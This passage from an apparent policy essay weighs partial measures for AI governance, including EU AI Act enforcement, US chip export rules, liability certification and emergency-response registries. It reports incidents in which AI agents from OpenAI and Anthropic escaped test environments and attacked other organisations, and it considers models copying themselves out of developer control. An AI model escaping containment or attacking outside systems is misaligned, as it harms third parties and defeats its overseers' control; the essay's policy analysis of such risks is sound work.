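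A waiver would allow companies to agree on a limit, but it would not help them settle on one or tell whether the others were keeping it. Even companies that make an arrangement with a government can face political hostility. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four car makers that had agreed with California to stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the case after a few months, but the investigation might still discourage companies from accepting a limit that the White House opposes.

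### The United States and China

Antitrust law would not prevent an agreement between governments. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. By a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides had reportedly reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. But Trump rejected global rules for AI.

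The incident channel could be valuable even without any limits on AI. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might stop officials from mistaking the attack for a deliberate act of war. Both governments benefit from being able to call each other, so neither has much reason to abandon the channel.

The military understanding continues earlier talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such understandings concern how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep them and still train larger models as fast as they liked. They would also be hard to verify, because an outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a machine approved it.

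Trump's position leaves the larger proposals without a government to lead them. Scher and colleagues' treaty needs the United States and China to join first, and Amodei's third step depends on agreements between them. His position also limits what American companies can do on their own. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

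American developers' lead over Chinese developers may be short. Assuming the Chinese keep up their present pace, Scher and colleagues estimate that the lead would last about six months if the Americans stopped completely, about a year if they worked at half speed, and about two years if they worked at three-quarters speed.

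## What can be achieved if only some developers change?

A law that covers only Europe or only California can bind a company based elsewhere if it wants to sell there. Other partial measures work through the supply of chips, protection from lawsuits, or plans for an emergency. None of these measures needs every developer to take part, but all are open to leakage, which happens when the restricted activity moves to parties or places that the rule does not cover.

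### Laws tied to a market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including those that did not sign the code of practice. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider must document its model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Releasing such a model openly doesn't exempt the provider.

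Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far it has only requested information. It sent the first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48.

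On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Investing.com's *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten* cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to formally investigate both companies, perhaps not until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is examining the answers.

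American states have passed narrower laws. California's, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Anthropic supported transparency legislation in both states and in Illinois in 2025, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). Virkkunen said in November that several American states, which she did not name, were also investigating.

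Disclosure laws leave the main decision, whether to release a model, to the developer. A company could publish its framework, file every report and still release a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous, if the framework allowed it.

How strict a market-based rule can be depends on how much the market is worth to developers. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its profits in the EU. It will comply with an EU testing rule that costs it 2 per cent of its worldwide profits. But if an EU cap on training would cost it 30 per cent, it would make more money by leaving the EU and training as before.

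The other gap concerns AI that has not yet been sold. While OpenAI was still testing its agents, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but the Commission could treat such incidents as a failure to assess risk properly, according to the report on the planned investigations.

### Control of chips

Even a developer that never sells its models needs advanced chips to train them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Governments with authority over these companies can therefore restrict developers that haven't agreed to any rules.

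The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) judges that the controls have worked reasonably well. They seem to have held back China's AI industry as a whole, but they did not stop DeepSeek from building models close to the frontier. They also led smugglers to move chips through other countries and gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

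Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Meta's worldwide capacity was about the same at the start of 2024. In May 2025, American guidance treated training AI for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a warning sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

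The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that pool their capacity count as one. An exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, and if the operator won't explain, the law presumes the exporter knew about any restricted use. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

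The licence requirement can apply to chips that are already abroad. An overseas data centre needs a licence to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one.

By rough arithmetic, 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. They could repeat the training run behind DeepSeek-V3.2 in about four months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than eight years. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power for modest models but should make it hard to rent enough for the largest. A real weakness is that this depends on customers not hiding who owns them. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according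 to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The government can also approve exceptions, since it will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Unlike an agreed limit, export controls restrain only the other side. American developers can still train models as large as they like, so the controls make AI development safer only if the United States uses its longer lead to slow down. China gains nothing by complying and has a strong reason to build chips that the United States can't withhold. Ball thinks it is inevitable that China will build them, and expects the controls to stop working as a tool of foreign policy when it does. Under an agreed limit, each government would give something up in return for the other's restraint, and would have a reason to admit inspectors.

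### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes a scheme that a developer might join even if no rival did. A government commission would license private certifiers, and any developer could ask one to check whether the developer met published standards for safety and security. The certifier would audit the developer about once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for compensation when a user caused harm by misusing its models. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

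Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $200 million a year, and certification that would protect it from them costs $50 million. It gains $150 million by getting certified, whatever its rivals do. Ball thinks certification could also help developers win corporate customers. But if courts rarely held developers responsible for their users' actions, the protection would be worth little and few developers would get certified.

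Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients, even those that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $30 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $200 million. The lenient certifier is worth choosing only if the chance of losing protection that year is below 15 per cent. If each client has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing a scandal that ends the licence, the chance of losing protection is 4 per cent when the certifier has one client and about 18 per cent when it has five. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with many careless clients.

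The threat to revoke a certifier's licence might fail if the largest developers all used that certifier. Revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it. Developers who foresaw this could safely choose the same certifier.

Certification would also leave gaps. A developer that fails its audit can still release its model, and a foreign company with no assets in the United States has little to fear from American courts. The protection doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing, so certification would give developers no new reason to prevent such harm.

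### Plans for when prevention fails

The escaped agents are an example of prevention failing. Isaak Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have planned in detail how to prevent disasters but have hardly planned together how to respond to one. He proposes that a public authority run a registry describing possible emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside.

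Comparing the plans could expose mistakes before an emergency. For instance, a developer might plan to wait for its cloud provider to shut down a runaway model, while the provider planned to wait for the developer's instructions. The two could fix this problem by exchanging plans, even if no other company did. Mengesha thinks a useful registry could start with a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

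Plans can help even against agents from a developer that takes no part. A cloud company can practise blocking malicious agents no matter who built them, though it cannot switch off a model running in someone else's data centre.

However, companies underinvest in this work because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose good preparation costs a company 10 and prevents 30 of expected harm, of which 27 would fall on other companies and the public. The company would spend 10 to gain 3, so it would not prepare even if all its rivals did. Getting everyone to start on the same day would not change that. Mengesha adds that companies prefer vague plans, because a clear trigger limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators.

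He would reward good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and make companies forfeit a deposit if they failed to act as promised. Some companies might still file impressive plans that they couldn't carry out. A more basic difficulty is that companies may not notice the emergency they are supposed to respond to. ECO reports Virkkunen saying that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

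### If one developer could cause a catastrophe

Scher and colleagues think measures like these cannot be enough, because they would only postpone a catastrophe until a hold-out caught up. They also doubt that better defences would save us, because some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may get powerful AI before the defenders are ready.

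Whether partial restraint only postpones a catastrophe depends partly on how the danger arises. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing one, and a safety rule halves that chance for each developer that follows it. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe.

| Period | Nobody follows the rule | Four of five follow it | All five follow it |
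|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 5 years | 40% | 26% | 22% |
| 20 years | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| 50 years | 99% | 95% | 92% |

A rule that only four of the five developers follow achieves most of what it would if all five did. But if the danger never ends, a catastrophe becomes very likely however many developers take part, so even full participation mainly delays it. If researchers learn to build safe systems after five years, the four-developer rule will have cut the risk of a catastrophe in that time from 40 to 26 per cent.

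Scher and colleagues instead fear a level of capability that is catastrophic for whoever reaches it first. In that case, the date of the catastrophe depends on the fastest developer outside the rule, however careful the others are. A partial halt then delays the catastrophe only by the time this developer needs to catch up.

Even that delay could be valuable if people used it well. Some researchers hope to use AI systems to do many years of safety research in a year or two. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but they call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on this. They also warn that control gets harder with time, as chips spread and governments build secret facilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as which models they train. A delay is therefore more useful if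 governments use it to find and monitor chips.

Partial rules can help with that. The November rule gives overseas data centres a reason to find out who their customers are, and a treaty's inspectors would need the same information. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees asked Congress to add four bills on chip controls to the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Ball expects chances for international agreement to be brief, and thinks the United States could use them better if it already had methods that worked at home. But China may distrust methods that the United States developed to deny it chips.

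Supporters also hope that a small group of participants will grow. Mengesha suggests that countries start with compatible but not identical procedures and connect them later as trust builds. Scher and colleagues' plan also begins with transparency and confidence-building, so they object more to stopping at partial measures than to starting with them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels is interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

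A group of members does not grow automatically, as the collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance showed. A developer outside a training cap can also harm the members before it joins, unlike the newcomers in Weber's experiments. Outsiders are more likely to join if they gain something from it, such as access to chips or to a large market.

### Large companies and rich democracies

Rules that cover only part of the world can also favour the companies that already dominate the industry. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. California reduces this problem by reserving its strictest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. But that exemption also allows leakage, because better algorithms will let smaller companies build models as capable as today's largest.

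A fixed threshold for training compute has the opposite fault. Ball points out that as the frontier advances, a threshold meant for the leading models comes to cover ordinary ones, including those of small firms that may not be able to afford compliance. He would instead regulate each leading company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. That would spare newcomers, but someone would still have to decide when a newcomer had become dangerous enough to include.

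Ryan's criticism concerns countries. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models after independent testing, and that a coalition of democracies should coordinate these rules, share chips among its members and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan objects that the coalition could not inspect some of the places it most needs to see, because they are in countries it excludes. He also doubts that other countries would respect rules they didn't help write. Many developing countries have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, so an AI disaster could hurt them badly, but Ryan reads the essay as treating them only as possible recipients of the coalition's benefits.

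Ryan contrasts this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, which cover rivals as well as allies. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying compliance with AI rules, and the most exposed countries to help set the standards. He admits that broad talks can fail too. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons ban after a decade of work.

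His point about inspection seems stronger than his point about legitimacy, at least for laws tied to a market. The EU can demand information from Chinese companies that sell models there, even though China had no say in the AI Act. But the EU cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without China's consent. A coalition that began with the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, could place inspectors in the two countries that do most frontier training. The coalition would do less for legitimacy, because two governments would be setting limits for everyone else.
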